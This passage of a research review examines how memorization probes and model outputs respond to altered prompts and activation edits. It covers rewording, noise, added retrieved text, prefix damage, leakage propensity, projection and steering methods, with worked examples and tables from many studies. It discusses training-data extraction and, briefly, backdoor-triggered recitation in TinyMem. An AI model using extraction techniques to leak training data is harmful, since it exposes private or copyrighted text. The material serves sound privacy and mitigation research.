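These results don't show whether the detector was more stable than the model's answers. Exact completion and perplexity measure how well the model predicts the wording of a problem, whereas the detector uses the activations from which the model starts its answer. A closer comparison would record whether the model still gave the same answer after each change. He and colleagues show one problem that the model solved in both its original and rephrased versions, but their main results don't include answer accuracy for the four versions.

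The detector could also be recognizing the kind of problem, because the contaminated and clean problems came from different benchmarks and He and colleagues report no blind baseline. GPT-4o-mini was told to keep every number and formula unchanged, so the parts that best identify a maths problem remained after all three changes. In another test, He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on a set of problems and applied the same detector before and after. The share flagged rose from 2.2% to as much as 45.1%, so the detector doesn't respond only to the type of problem. But exact completion rose from 17.8% to 78.5%, so the detector missed many problems the model could now complete exactly.

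### Noise in the first layer

Rewording changes a prompt in many ways at once. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, kept the wording fixed and added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer. They set the noise to a fixed fraction of the typical size of the activations, from 0.1 to 0.5. They studied 20 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

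They gave each model 32 tokens and scored memorization as the share of the next 32 tokens that greedy decoding reproduced. They measured the noise's effect on these scores with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one text in ten fell from a score of 1 to 0 and the rest did not change, the distance would be 0.1. To measure the effect inside the model, they used cosine similarity to compare the attention heads' outputs with and without noise. A similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

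Memorization scores shifted further as the noise grew, and the models' internal states for the original and altered prompts became less similar in the early layers. The similarity generally recovered in later layers, so the models removed some of the noise, but it recovered less for memorized text. Chen and colleagues conclude that reciting memorized text depends on more sensitive pathways than ordinary prediction does.

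In the early layers, the feedforward blocks' outputs stayed closer to the noise-free run for memorized text than for unmemorized text, but in the later layers the order reversed. A reading from the early layers could therefore make memorized text look unusually stable while the later layers are failing to reproduce it.

Noise reduced memorization much more in some models than in others. In OLMo1 7B, the highest rate of memorization dropped from near 0.1 to 0.001, while in the largest OLMo2 model it changed very little. Noise also raised the share of code, mathematics and other highly structured text in what Pythia 12B reproduced exactly, from 74% without noise to 91% at the highest noise level. In the OLMo3 models, the mix of texts hardly changed.

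Chen and colleagues didn't train a memorization probe, and similarity to the noise-free run can't replace one, because a linear probe's output changes only when the activations change along the probe's direction. The similarity results are also averaged over groups of texts, so they don't show whether the texts with the largest internal changes were the ones the model stopped reciting. Applying a probe in the same experiment would test this directly.

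### Removing key information from a question

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, returned to changing the prompt itself. They studied three open models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They wanted to find out which maths problems had been part of that training. For each problem, they wrote similar questions, replaced key details in all of them with blanks, and measured how far the average activations moved. They then compared the original with its neighbours:

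shift score = (S₀ − μ) / σ

S₀ is the distance the original question moved, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the similar questions. If the original moved 12 units and the similar questions moved 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the score is 2. Problems from the training data generally had higher scores, so removing key details moved their activations unusually far.

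Gwak and colleagues combined this with two related measures, one of them based on how much the activations varied when they rephrased the blanked questions. For the model LIMR, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.80, better than any output-based detector they tried. For Eurus, adding it to the strongest output-based score gave the best result, 0.73. This suggests that the activations and the output contained partly different information. But each test used only 30 training problems and 30 others, so the rough 95% range around 0.73 runs from 0.60 to 0.86. The other problems all came from a 2026 competition, so the two sets may also differ in source and style.

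The comparison also measures how well each score identifies training problems. It doesn't show whether the questions whose activations moved furthest were the ones whose answers changed most. Recording the answer to every blanked and rephrased question, alongside the activations, would make it possible to check this.

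## Altered prompts with only the output measured

Slonski recorded both the probe's results and the model's output, but only for speeches in one small model. Larger studies have changed prompts in similar ways but recorded only what the model predicted or wrote. Because they used no probe, they show only how much the output changes, which is what a probe would have to predict.

### Text added before the passage

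Satvaty and colleagues tested the instruction-following versions of Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Falcon 7B on 50,000 random passages from the web-page portion of the Pile. They gave each model 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a passage and computed the probability of the next 32 tokens.

They scored every suffix under three conditions. In one, the prompt contained only the prefix. In the other two, the prefix followed either the most similar or the least similar document from a collection of 67,655 Stack Exchange, PubMed and Wikipedia texts. Adding a document imitates retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's prompt.

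To see whether the same suffixes were extractable (a log-probability above −16) under two conditions, Satvaty and colleagues divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one, a ratio called the Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For Llama with 32-token prefixes, 116 suffixes were extractable without a document and 95 with the relevant one. The overlap was 0.715, which means that 88 suffixes were in both sets and 123 in at least one. The relevant document therefore removed 28 suffixes and added 7. The same calculation gives the "lost" and "gained" columns for the other rows:

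| Model | Prefix tokens | Extractable, no document | Lost | Gained | Extractable, relevant document | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 116 | 28 | 7 | 95 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 384 | 23 | 26 | 387 | 0.880 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 | 659 | 24 | 37 | 672 | 0.912 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 87 | 22 | 9 | 74 | 0.677 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64 | 325 | 32 | 24 | 317 | 0.840 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 | 582 | 22 | 32 | 592 | 0.912 |
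| Falcon 7B | 32 | 44 | 7 | 7 | 44 | 0.725 |
| Falcon 7B | 64 | 285 | 17 | 11 | 279 | 0.905 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 | 571 | 16 | 12 | 567 | 0.952 |

Most extractable suffixes stayed extractable whatever text came first. Satvaty and colleagues call those that stayed extractable under all three conditions the robust core. It was the largest group at thresholds from −22 to −10, and it grew with the length of the prefix. The added text could interfere more when the prefix was short. This may partly explain why moving a speech into a book raised the loss so much in Slonski's test, which scored tokens near the start of the speech.

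Context can change which suffixes are extractable without changing how many are. With 32-token prefixes, Falcon had 44 extractable suffixes both with and without the relevant document, but seven of them were different. Satvaty and colleagues conclude that context suppresses extraction more often than it enables it. That holds for the shortest prefixes in Llama and OLMo, but with 128-token prefixes the relevant document added more extractable suffixes than it removed in both models.

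Most of the suffixes that changed status were close to the threshold. A suffix at −15.5 needs only a small decrease to fall below −16, while one at −3 would have to become hundreds of thousands of times less likely.

There were exceptions. Llama gave one suffix from a classified advert a log-probability of −2.9, and an unrelated question about statistical plots lowered it to −49.6. After the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", the next lines had a log-probability of −21.2, which rose to −8.8 with retrieved text that included a question about a word for lovers of silence. At these probabilities, the lines would appear about once in 1.7 billion samples without the retrieved text and about once in 6,700 with it.

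Another suffix that became extractable only with context probably shouldn't count as memorization. Falcon's log-probability for this suffix, part of a forum post about a computer game, rose from −20.9 to −5.6, but the suffix repeats sentences already in the prefix. The model could have copied them from the prompt, and the added document may just have made copying more likely.

The format of the prompt affected extraction more than the added documents did. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, extraction fell substantially in all three models. In this format, the suffix no longer directly followed the prefix as it had in training. Chatbots normally put a user's message inside such a template, so the figures in the table don't give the extraction rate for ordinary chat.

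### Is memorized text easy to disturb?

Although memorized text mostly survives when other text precedes it, other researchers identify memorization by how easily a small change disrupts it. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) call this the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis. It predicts that a slight change to the input causes an abrupt drop in performance on memorized material, while performance on material the model understands declines gradually. They illustrate it with GPT-4o, whose completion of a Shakespeare poem deteriorated suddenly as they corrupted the text, unlike its completion of a recent BBC article.

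Djiré and colleagues applied the idea to eight code models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and 19 benchmarks. They rephrased the task descriptions or renamed variables in the code, in steps of increasing strength, and collected three answers at each step. Their score is the largest drop between neighbouring steps:

sensitivity = max over j of (mⱼ − mⱼ₊₁)

Here mⱼ is the average performance at step j. If performance goes from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2, the sensitivity is 0.55. If the same total decline is spread evenly over the same number of steps, the sensitivity is 0.175.

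StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above the other models. According to Djiré and colleagues, its training data included APPS, so this result fits the hypothesis. They also list CodeContest among its training data, but StarCoder's sensitivity on that benchmark was not similarly high. On CVEFixes, a collection of security patches that researchers often suspect has leaked into training data, all models had sensitivities below 0.1.

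Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can mean that the model memorized the problem or that it never learned enough to handle the altered version. They add that a low score doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that has seen an item very often may learn to tolerate noise around it. They suggest this could have happened with CVEFixes. A model that fails at every step also has a sensitivity near 0, so readers need to consider the score together with performance on the original input.

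#### Replacing most of the prefix

A more direct comparison of memorized and other text comes from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*. They gave Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters the first 32 tokens of about 10,000 training sequences. They then inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in those prefixes. To put the four kinds of change on one scale, they defined

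strength = α · A + (1 − α) · R

where A is the average distance that tokens moved, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, R is the share of token pairs whose order changed, and α sets the balance between the two. This works for shuffling but not for replacement, because the tokens that remain keep their positions and order even if most of the prefix is gone. The main results use the number of altered tokens instead.

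Zhang, Zhao and colleagues score memorization as the share of adjacent token pairs from the true continuation that appear in the model's output, and they count a sequence as memorized if it scores above 0.5. When they replaced 30 of the 32 prefix tokens given to Pythia 12B, the score fell by 0.6 for memorized sequences and 0.01 for the rest. They take this as evidence that memorized content is more fragile.

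That comparison is biased towards their conclusion. Unmemorized sequences start at or below 0.5 by definition, so they can't fall by 0.6. Replacing almost the whole prefix is also more than a slight change, because it leaves little of the original text to prompt the model.

The paper also links fragility to redundancy, meaning how much of a text a reader could recover from the rest of it. It reports that about 79% of memorized sequences have low redundancy and that these are about twice as vulnerable. But its average redundancy values lie between 4.15 and 4.45, which its formula can't produce. They would fit the entropy of a 32-token sequence, which is at most 5 bits. If they are entropies, low values indicate repetitive text, so the more vulnerable sequences would be the more redundant ones.

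#### Puzzles with a new answer

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, also measure memorization by how badly a model copes with altered input. They used puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is which. They trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, then altered the puzzles slightly and computed

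LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. The score is the model's original accuracy multiplied by one minus this ratio. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5. A model scores 0 if it solves nothing or if it solves everything both times, so readers need the accuracy to interpret a low score. On training puzzles with eight people, the score was about 0.5 under some of the changes. The models' accuracy on new puzzles also improved during the same training, so they had learned something general.

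When Xie and colleagues changed a statement in a puzzle, they made sure that the solution changed too, so a model that kept giving its memorized answer was wrong. Llama's score reached about 0.8 when they redefined knights as liars, and they suggest that the model ignored the new definition. If so, the high score came from an answer that stayed the same when it should have changed. This is almost the reverse of a model that stops reciting a memorized passage after a small edit.

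### What the model needs in the prompt

Satvaty and colleagues left the prefix intact and added text before it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues damaged the prefix, which removed words the model would have used to predict what came next. Both results can be true because a model may reliably recite a passage after almost any added text and still need most of the prefix's original words to do so.

Memorized text isn't always more fragile, even when researchers damage the prefix itself. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, and found 442 paragraphs for which the model reproduced 50 tokens exactly from a 50-token prefix. The researchers then replaced one prefix token at a time with a random one and counted how many tokens of the new continuation matched the original before the first difference.

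Replacing a single token could be enough to make the model depart from a memorized paragraph. In a newsletter sign-up notice, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, reduced the match by 45 of 50 tokens. On average, though, the continuations of memorized paragraphs were harder to change than those of unmemorized ones. Stoehr and colleagues measured how much each continuation changed, so unmemorized paragraphs could show an effect too. They suggest that an unmemorized text has several continuations of similar probability, and the model can easily switch from one to another.

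The count also exaggerates some of the damage because it stops at the first difference. In another notice, the model wrote "03" in place of the words "three actions", then continued with the original text for several sentences. This continuation would score 0, although a reader would recognize the passage at once. The important tokens were often rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe". Stoehr and colleagues propose that the model may use a paragraph's rare words to identify and retrieve it.

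#### The start of the training window

An undamaged prefix doesn't guarantee recall either. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with excerpts from old books. Each excerpt was 8,192 tokens long, the most the models could process at once, and groups of 500 excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times. They prompted the models with text from the start of an excerpt or from further in, and called the number of skipped tokens the offset.

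Recall was best when the prompt began at the very start of the window, and it dropped sharply as the offset grew. At offsets of 64 and 128 tokens, longer prefixes improved recall, but not to its level without an offset. Without an offset, the smaller models recalled more from short prefixes than from long ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Xu and colleagues argue that the models rely heavily on the first tokens in the window to find the memorized text. But a prompt with an offset leaves out the opening and also moves the remaining text to a new position, so the test doesn't show which change matters more.

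In a further experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with other book text before training. They prompted the model with 500 tokens from the unchanged part and measured overlap with the next 500 by ROUGE-L, the share of the original that appears in the output in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, with perplexity converted into loss:

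| Passage's place in the training window | Times seen | Overlap with original | Mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.185 | 2.78 |
| Start | 128 | 0.965 | 0.01 |
| After 4,000 tokens of other text | 1 | 0.176 | 4.41 |
| After 4,000 tokens of other text | 128 | 0.181 | 1.29 |

After 128 exposures, the text from deep in the window had become much more predictable to the model, but the model's continuation was no closer to that text than an unrelated passage would be. A probe trained to track the loss could detect this change, but the result would look like a false alarm when compared with the generated text.

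The documents that Satvaty and colleagues added also moved passages to new positions, but this had much less effect. One likely reason is that widely copied web text occurs at many positions in the training data, whereas Xu and colleagues' excerpts always started in the same place. Xu and colleagues also tested suffixes of 500 tokens, compared with 32 in Satvaty and colleagues' study.

### What a model can leak and what it tends to leak

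Prompting a model with part of a training text measures what it can reproduce when someone tries to extract that text. Ordinary users usually don't have the opening of the text, so the model could reproduce training data at a very different rate in normal use. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, call what a model can reproduce its capability and how often it reproduces training data in normal use its propensity.

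They tested three base models, which had no further training as assistants: Comma and DFM Decoder, each with 7 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 32B, which is larger than the models in most probing studies. DFM Decoder is Comma with extra training, mainly on Danish text. Developers have published the training data of all three, so the researchers could search it for every output. They used five kinds of prompt:

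- no text at all
- one common word
- an everyday sentence
- a sentence similar to the training data but not in it
- the first 50 tokens of a training document

They drew 10 samples for each written prompt and 10,000 in total for each setting. The table shows the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, leaving out loops of repeated text:

| Model and training data searched | No text | Common word | Everyday sentence | Similar sentence | Exact prefix |
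|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.1% |
| OLMo 3 32B, English | 41.4% | 8.6% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 9.0% |

The models produced far fewer long copies when prompted with whole sentences than with exact prefixes. With no prompt, the rate was higher than with exact prefixes in three of the four rows. DFM Decoder's English rate was low because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt. Much of the text copied without a prompt was licences, code and templates. But 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt copied text whose first 50 tokens occur only once in its training data, compared with 5.1% after exact prefixes.

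Barmina and colleagues summarize the comparison in a propensity score:

propensity = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

f_p is the rate without an attempt at extraction and f_c is the rate with exact prefixes. For OLMo 3 with no text, it is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82. A score of 0.5 means equal rates, whether both are 1% or both are 40%, so it says nothing about how much the model leaks. The prefixes also came from randomly chosen documents, most of which the models hadn't memorized, so f_c isn't an upper limit on what someone could extract.

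Given an exact prefix from a document, the models reproduced that document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, so most of the long copies came from other documents. A probe could therefore correctly find that the prompted document was not memorized and still fail to predict that the output would contain copied text.

The test included no chatbots, and further training can change both rates. The sentences weren't real user requests either. Many users name a book or its author without quoting it, and Barmina and colleagues didn't test such prompts.

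### What a single probe score could forecast

Suppose an auditor runs a probe once on each passage, with nothing added to the prompt, and treats the score as a fixed property of the passage. Suppose the probe is also perfect, flagging exactly the 116 suffixes that Llama could reproduce from 32-token prefixes in Satvaty and colleagues' test. With the relevant document placed before the prefix, 28 of the 116 flags (24%) would be wrong, and the probe would miss 7 of the 95 extractable suffixes. With 128-token prefixes, about 4% of a perfect probe's flags would be wrong, and it would miss 6% of the extractable suffixes. The score could therefore predict extraction quite well across different introductions if the prefix was long.

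A stored score would predict the output much less well across prefix lengths. A list of 116 passages can cover at most 18% of the 659 that were extractable with a 128-token prefix. Using the chat template or damaging the prefix would also change the output but not the stored score.

A graded score could be more useful than a yes-or-no flag. Most changes of status happen near the threshold, so a score that closely followed the log-probability would show which passages were borderline. It would still not have predicted the fall in the advert's log-probability from −2.9 to −49.6.

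Xie and colleagues tested something close to such a forecast by training a linear classifier on Llama 3 8B's activations for the original three-person puzzles to predict which ones the model would still solve after a change. The best layer had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that used only the text. The test set contained at most 200 puzzles, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.77 at its narrowest, and choosing the best of many layers inflates the score. The activations may have contained some information about how stable the answer was, but not enough for a reliable forecast. The classifier also predicted whether the model would solve altered puzzles, not whether it would recite text.

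Running the probe again on every new prompt would remove the problem of a stale score. But without adding a probe, none of these experiments can show whether the new scores would change with the output.

Even a perfect forecast for each prompt wouldn't give the rate at which a passage leaks in use. That rate also depends on how often each prompt occurs:

P(leak) = sum over prompts x of P(x) · P(passage | x)

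If a model reproduces a passage half the time when it sees the opening, but only one prompt in a million contains that opening, those prompts add one leak per two million prompts. A passage that the model sometimes writes without any cue could leak more often, even if its opening triggers it less reliably. A probe might help estimate P(passage | x), the probability that the model outputs the passage given prompt x, but P(x), the probability of that prompt, depends on what people type.

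## Experiments that change the activations a probe reads

Changing the prompt alters a model's activations in many ways at once, so it can't show whether the model uses what a probe reads. To test this, researchers edit the activations while the model runs. If the direction the probe reads causes the model to recite memorized text, removing that direction should stop the recitation.

Slonski stopped Pythia 1B from reciting memorized text by pushing its activations along the probe's direction. But when Rupa and Andy removed a probe's direction from Pythia-70M's activations, the model recited almost as well as before.

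### What removing a direction does

The standard edit is a projection. If w is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (h · w)w

This leaves nothing along w and keeps everything at right angles to it.

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. A memorized passage gives (2, 3) and an unmemorized one gives (−2, 0). The model chooses between the true next token, whose logit is the second number, and one alternative, whose logit is always 0. It then gives the true token a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 95%, in the memorized passage and 50% in the other. Three different probe directions separate these two passages perfectly, but removing them has three different effects:

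| Direction removed | Memorized passage | Probability of true token | Other passage | Probability of true token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 95% | (−2, 0) | 50% |
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 95% | (0, 0) | 50% |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 50% | (−2, 0) | 50% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.72, 0.96) | 72% | (−0.72, 0.96) | 72% |

The direction (1, 0) classifies the passages perfectly but has no effect on the output. Removing it makes the old probe score both passages 0, but a new probe could still tell them apart by the second number. The direction (0.8, 0.6) points from one passage's activations to the other's. Removing it makes the two identical and weakens the recitation without stopping it. We can't tell from a probe's high accuracy which of these directions it has found.

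### Earlier searches for the source of recitation

Earlier research looked for the weights or neurons that store a memorized passage. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested methods for finding them in two ways. First, they wrote a new piece of information into a small set of weights and checked whether a method could identify those weights. Second, they switched off the neurons that a method had picked and measured how much of a memorized passage the model lost. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), switching off these neurons often affected other memorized passages too. An edit can therefore stop a model from reciting a passage even if the edited neurons aren't specific to that passage.

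Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, argue that models have no separate mechanism for reciting memorized text. They continued training Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and inserted new web texts, some with their tokens shuffled. After training on a text once, in a batch of 128, the largest model could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens on average from ordinary text, but only 5 from shuffled text. When texts were repeated, later and better versions of a model memorized longer stretches. These results suggest that models memorize partly by using what they have already learned about language.

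Huang and colleagues then tested which memorized tokens depend on the prompt that triggers recitation. They replaced the residual stream at one prompt token and one layer with the vector from a random text, and checked whether the model's next token changed. These replacements changed only some of the memorized tokens. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model produces the others by ordinary language modelling, and that suppressing recitation without harming the model will be very difficult. The test can miss dependence when two prompt tokens carry the same information, because replacing either one alone changes nothing.

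In a very small network, recitation can run through a single component. Rupa and Andy trained their toy network on one secret, corrupted the prompt so that the network no longer produced it, and restored the output of one attention head at a time. They measured

effect = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

where P is the probability of the secret. One head out of 32 had an effect of 1.000, so restoring it alone brought the recitation back completely. In eight more networks, each trained on a different secret, the reported effects were 0.53 to 0.88.

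### A push along the probe's direction

Slonski's edit looks like a projection but squares the dot product:

h′ = h − α(h · w)²w

The square concentrates the change on tokens with a strong memorization signal. With α = 0.1, a token at 1 along the probe's direction moves to 0.9, while a token at 4 moves to 2.4. But a square is never negative, so the edit always pushes tokens towards the unmemorized side rather than removing the direction. With the same α, a token already at −4 moves further, to −5.6. With α = 0.5, a token at 4 ends up at −4.

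The strength α could differ between layers and types of activation. Slonski chose the values with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far. The goal was to raise the loss on memorized text to match the loss on unmemorized text, without changing the latter.

The search found an edit that removed the memorized passages' advantage on the curated samples and hardly changed the other passages. In Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, Pythia 1B had given the word "nation" a probability of almost 1 after "one day live in a". After the edit, its most likely next words were "house" (22%), "place" (11%), "world" (6%), "home" (5%) and "city" (4%), all of which make sense. The same method raised the loss on repeated text from nearly zero to about 3 nats, although some repetition remained.

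Slonski concludes that the probe's direction has a causal role. Slonski compares an ordinary detector to someone who looks for wheel tracks to find out whether a car has passed. Erasing the tracks doesn't change whether the car passed, but on this view the memorization probe detects the driving itself.

The experiment doesn't establish that much. The search optimized the same outcome that Slonski reports, and Slonski doesn't say whether the passages used for the search differed from those in the final comparison. The paper also has no control in which the same search tunes a push along random directions. A large enough push along almost any direction would disturb the output, because later layers respond to the whole vector and normalization rescales it.

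The edit didn't disrupt unmemorized text, and an edit along a random direction probably wouldn't avoid that as easily. This is evidence that the probe's direction shows where the model is reciting. It's weaker evidence that the model uses the direction to recite, because an edit that disrupts the model only when the probe detects recitation can stop the recitation even if the probe reads a by-product of it.

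### A projection that leaves recitation almost intact

Rupa and Andy used the plain projection, with nothing tuned on the output. They removed one probe direction at the fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers and measured their leave-one-out gap, the probe's accuracy on unseen memorized texts minus its accuracy on two sets of paraphrases:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the fourth layer | +0.643 | +0.161 |
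| Mean gap over all six layers | +0.323 | +0.193 |
| Loss on memorized texts (nats per token) | – | 0.053 to 0.116 higher |
| Loss on other text (nats per token) | 5.138 | 5.163 |

The gap at that layer shrank by three quarters, but the mean loss on the seven memorized texts rose by only 0.116 nats per token, from about 0.96. The paraphrases had to have a loss above 3, so the rise was less than 6% of the difference in loss between the memorized texts and the paraphrases.

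Still, a rise of 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token makes an exact 20-token copy about 3 to 10 times less likely in a random sample. The loss on memorized texts also rose two to five times as much as the loss on other text. The probe's direction may overlap slightly with directions that affect recitation, as (0.8, 0.6) does in the example. Rupa and Andy describe the two as separable, which fits the size of the effect, but they didn't remove random directions for comparison either.

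### Why the two results might differ

Rupa and Andy edited one layer, while Slonski searched for edit strengths across many layers. The difference matters because later layers can undo an edit. In Pythia-70M, the gap had partly recovered by the sixth layer, so the layers after the edit had rebuilt some of the signal from information that the projection left in place.

Dai and colleagues added a direction instead of removing one, and saw later layers undo this edit too. They fine-tuned a model on a set of texts (members) and took the difference between its average activations on members and on non-members. This direction was stable across resamples of the data, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.96 between estimates. They then added it to the residual stream to test whether membership became easier to detect. Adding it at layer 24 alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, which was not a significant gain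 (p = 0.07). Adding it at each of layers 24 to 27 gave 0.60 (p = 0.01), and reversing it gave chance performance.

By the final layer, the measure of how much of the added component remained was 0.05, compared with 0.75 for random directions, so the later layers weakened this direction in particular. The experiment is about membership, not recitation, but it shows how an edit at one layer can fail even when the direction carries real information.

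Removing more directions at more layers should make the removed information harder to rebuild. Rupa and Andy did this in Pythia-70M, fitting a new probe after each removal. Removing four directions at the last three layers lowered the probe's accuracy to 0.48, about chance. Rupa and Andy report an average change of +0.19 percentage points on five standard benchmarks, but they don't report the effect on recitation. The benchmarks can't show much damage anyway, because the unedited model was already close to guessing on three of them.

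They measured both the probe's accuracy and the likelihood of the memorized strings in the toy network, but only after editing its weights to suppress those strings. Removing 5 directions at every layer lowered the probe's best accuracy from 1.000 to 0.828 but made the strings about eight times as likely. Removing 30 lowered the accuracy to 0.656 and made the strings far less likely, but it also raised perplexity from 1.9 to 8.7, so the network became much worse at predicting text in general.

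LEACE, a broader kind of removal, also gave mixed results. It edits activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen label from them. Zhang and colleagues tried it on TinyMem, a set of small models for testing ways to reduce memorization. In the language models, it lowered the recitation of noisy training texts only from 17.6% to 13.2%. The models still recited texts with a backdoor, a trigger that sets off a memorized output, 100% of the time. In the maths models, recitation stopped, but accuracy fell from 97% to between 74% and 78%. The paper doesn't say which label LEACE erased. If it was memorized versus unmemorized, the language results support Rupa and Andy's point that information a linear probe can read may disappear while the recitation continues.

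The number of layers is therefore unlikely to explain everything. The tuning is at least as plausible a reason, since Slonski's search could keep shifting the activations further until the output changed, whereas a projection can only reduce a component of them to zero.

The probes were also trained on different data. Slonski used two million tokens, including tokens from the middle of memorized passages. Rupa and Andy used the activations at the last token of each of seven texts. With so few texts and 512 activations per layer, many directions fit the training data equally well, and training may not pick the one most relevant to recitation. A direction that marks the end of a memorized text may also contribute little to predicting its earlier words. The models differ in size too. The one with a billion parameters might have a clearer memorization signal than the one with 70 million, but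 neither paper tested this by running the other's edit.

### One direction to detect, another to correct

The method that Zhang and colleagues call Gated Subspace Steering doesn't need the probe's direction to have any effect on the output. It uses one direction, u, to detect recitation and another, v, to correct it:

h′ = h − β(u · h)v

The score u · h determines the size of the correction, β sets its overall strength, and v sets its direction. A gate applies the correction only when the score passes a threshold.

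In the earlier example, with u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and β = 1.5, the memorized passage moves from (2, 3) to (2, 0), and the probability of the true token falls from 95% to 50%. The probe's score stays at 2, so it still flags the passage even though recitation has stopped. Removing (1, 0) by projection had the reverse effect. A gate that responds only to high positive scores does not change the other passage's activations.

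Zhang and colleagues choose u and v as they did for their probe on unaltered text, by maximizing the sum of (u · h)(g · v) over positions with a positive log-likelihood ratio, where g is the gradient of the log-likelihood. If M is the sum of the products hgᵀ at these positions, that sum equals uᵀMv, and a small correction lowers the log-likelihood there by about β · uᵀMv. To find K pairs at once, they place the u vectors in the columns of a matrix U and the v vectors in V, then solve

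maximize trace(UᵀMV), subject to UᵀCU = I and VᵀV = I

C is the average of hhᵀ over the remaining positions, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The first constraint therefore fixes the probes' average response at those positions. The second constraint keeps the correction directions at right angles to one another.

The solution takes three steps and no repeated training:

1. Factor C into LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix.
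2. Compute the singular value decomposition L⁻¹M = PSQᵀ, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions ranked by strength.
3. Use the first K columns of Q as V, and multiply the first K columns of P by (Lᵀ)⁻¹ to get U.

This works because replacing U with LᵀU turns the first constraint into the usual requirement that the columns be orthonormal. The maximum is then the sum of the K largest singular values. The proof covers only small corrections without a gate, and it doesn't apply directly to the Pythia and Qwen results below, for which Zhang and colleagues used a simpler construction based on the difference between two such matrices.

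On TinyMem, the method reduced recitation to zero in all four settings. The maths models kept their accuracy, and the language models' perplexity rose from about 58 to 63. Larger models paid a higher price:

| Model and memorized text | Reproduced before | Reproduced after | Effect on other text or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, Pile passages | 52.9% | 6.9% | Perplexity 21.75 to 28.26 |
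| Pythia 6.9B, Pile passages | 89.3% | 7.0% | Perplexity 19.46 to 29.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths answers | 99.7% | 53.8% | Accuracy 98.2% to 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, healthcare documents | 91.3% | 2.7% | Perplexity 1.09 to 20.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invented personal records, 3 copies | 77% | 1% | Maths accuracy 61% to 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invented personal records, 8 copies | 100% | 84% | Maths accuracy 60% to 47% |

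The rise in perplexity for the Pythia models corresponds to 0.26 and 0.40 nats per token of ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues had trained the Qwen model further on the texts in the table, and the correction worked least well on the records the model had seen most often. Weaker settings did less damage. On the healthcare documents, one of them left 23.3% of the passages reproducible, with a perplexity of 2.02.

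Much of the increase in perplexity comes from the detector triggering corrections where the model isn't reciting. In a diagnostic test on Pythia 2.8B, Zhang and colleagues allowed corrections only where the model really was reciting, which a deployed system couldn't know. The model reproduced 9.7% of passages exactly, close to the 8.5% with the ordinary gate, but perplexity was 22.38 instead of 24.69. A more selective probe would therefore allow the same correction with a much smaller increase in perplexity. Requiring the probe to pass its threshold at two positions in a row helped on Pythia 2.8B, but on Qwen's maths answers it left 84.8% of the memorized answers reproducible.

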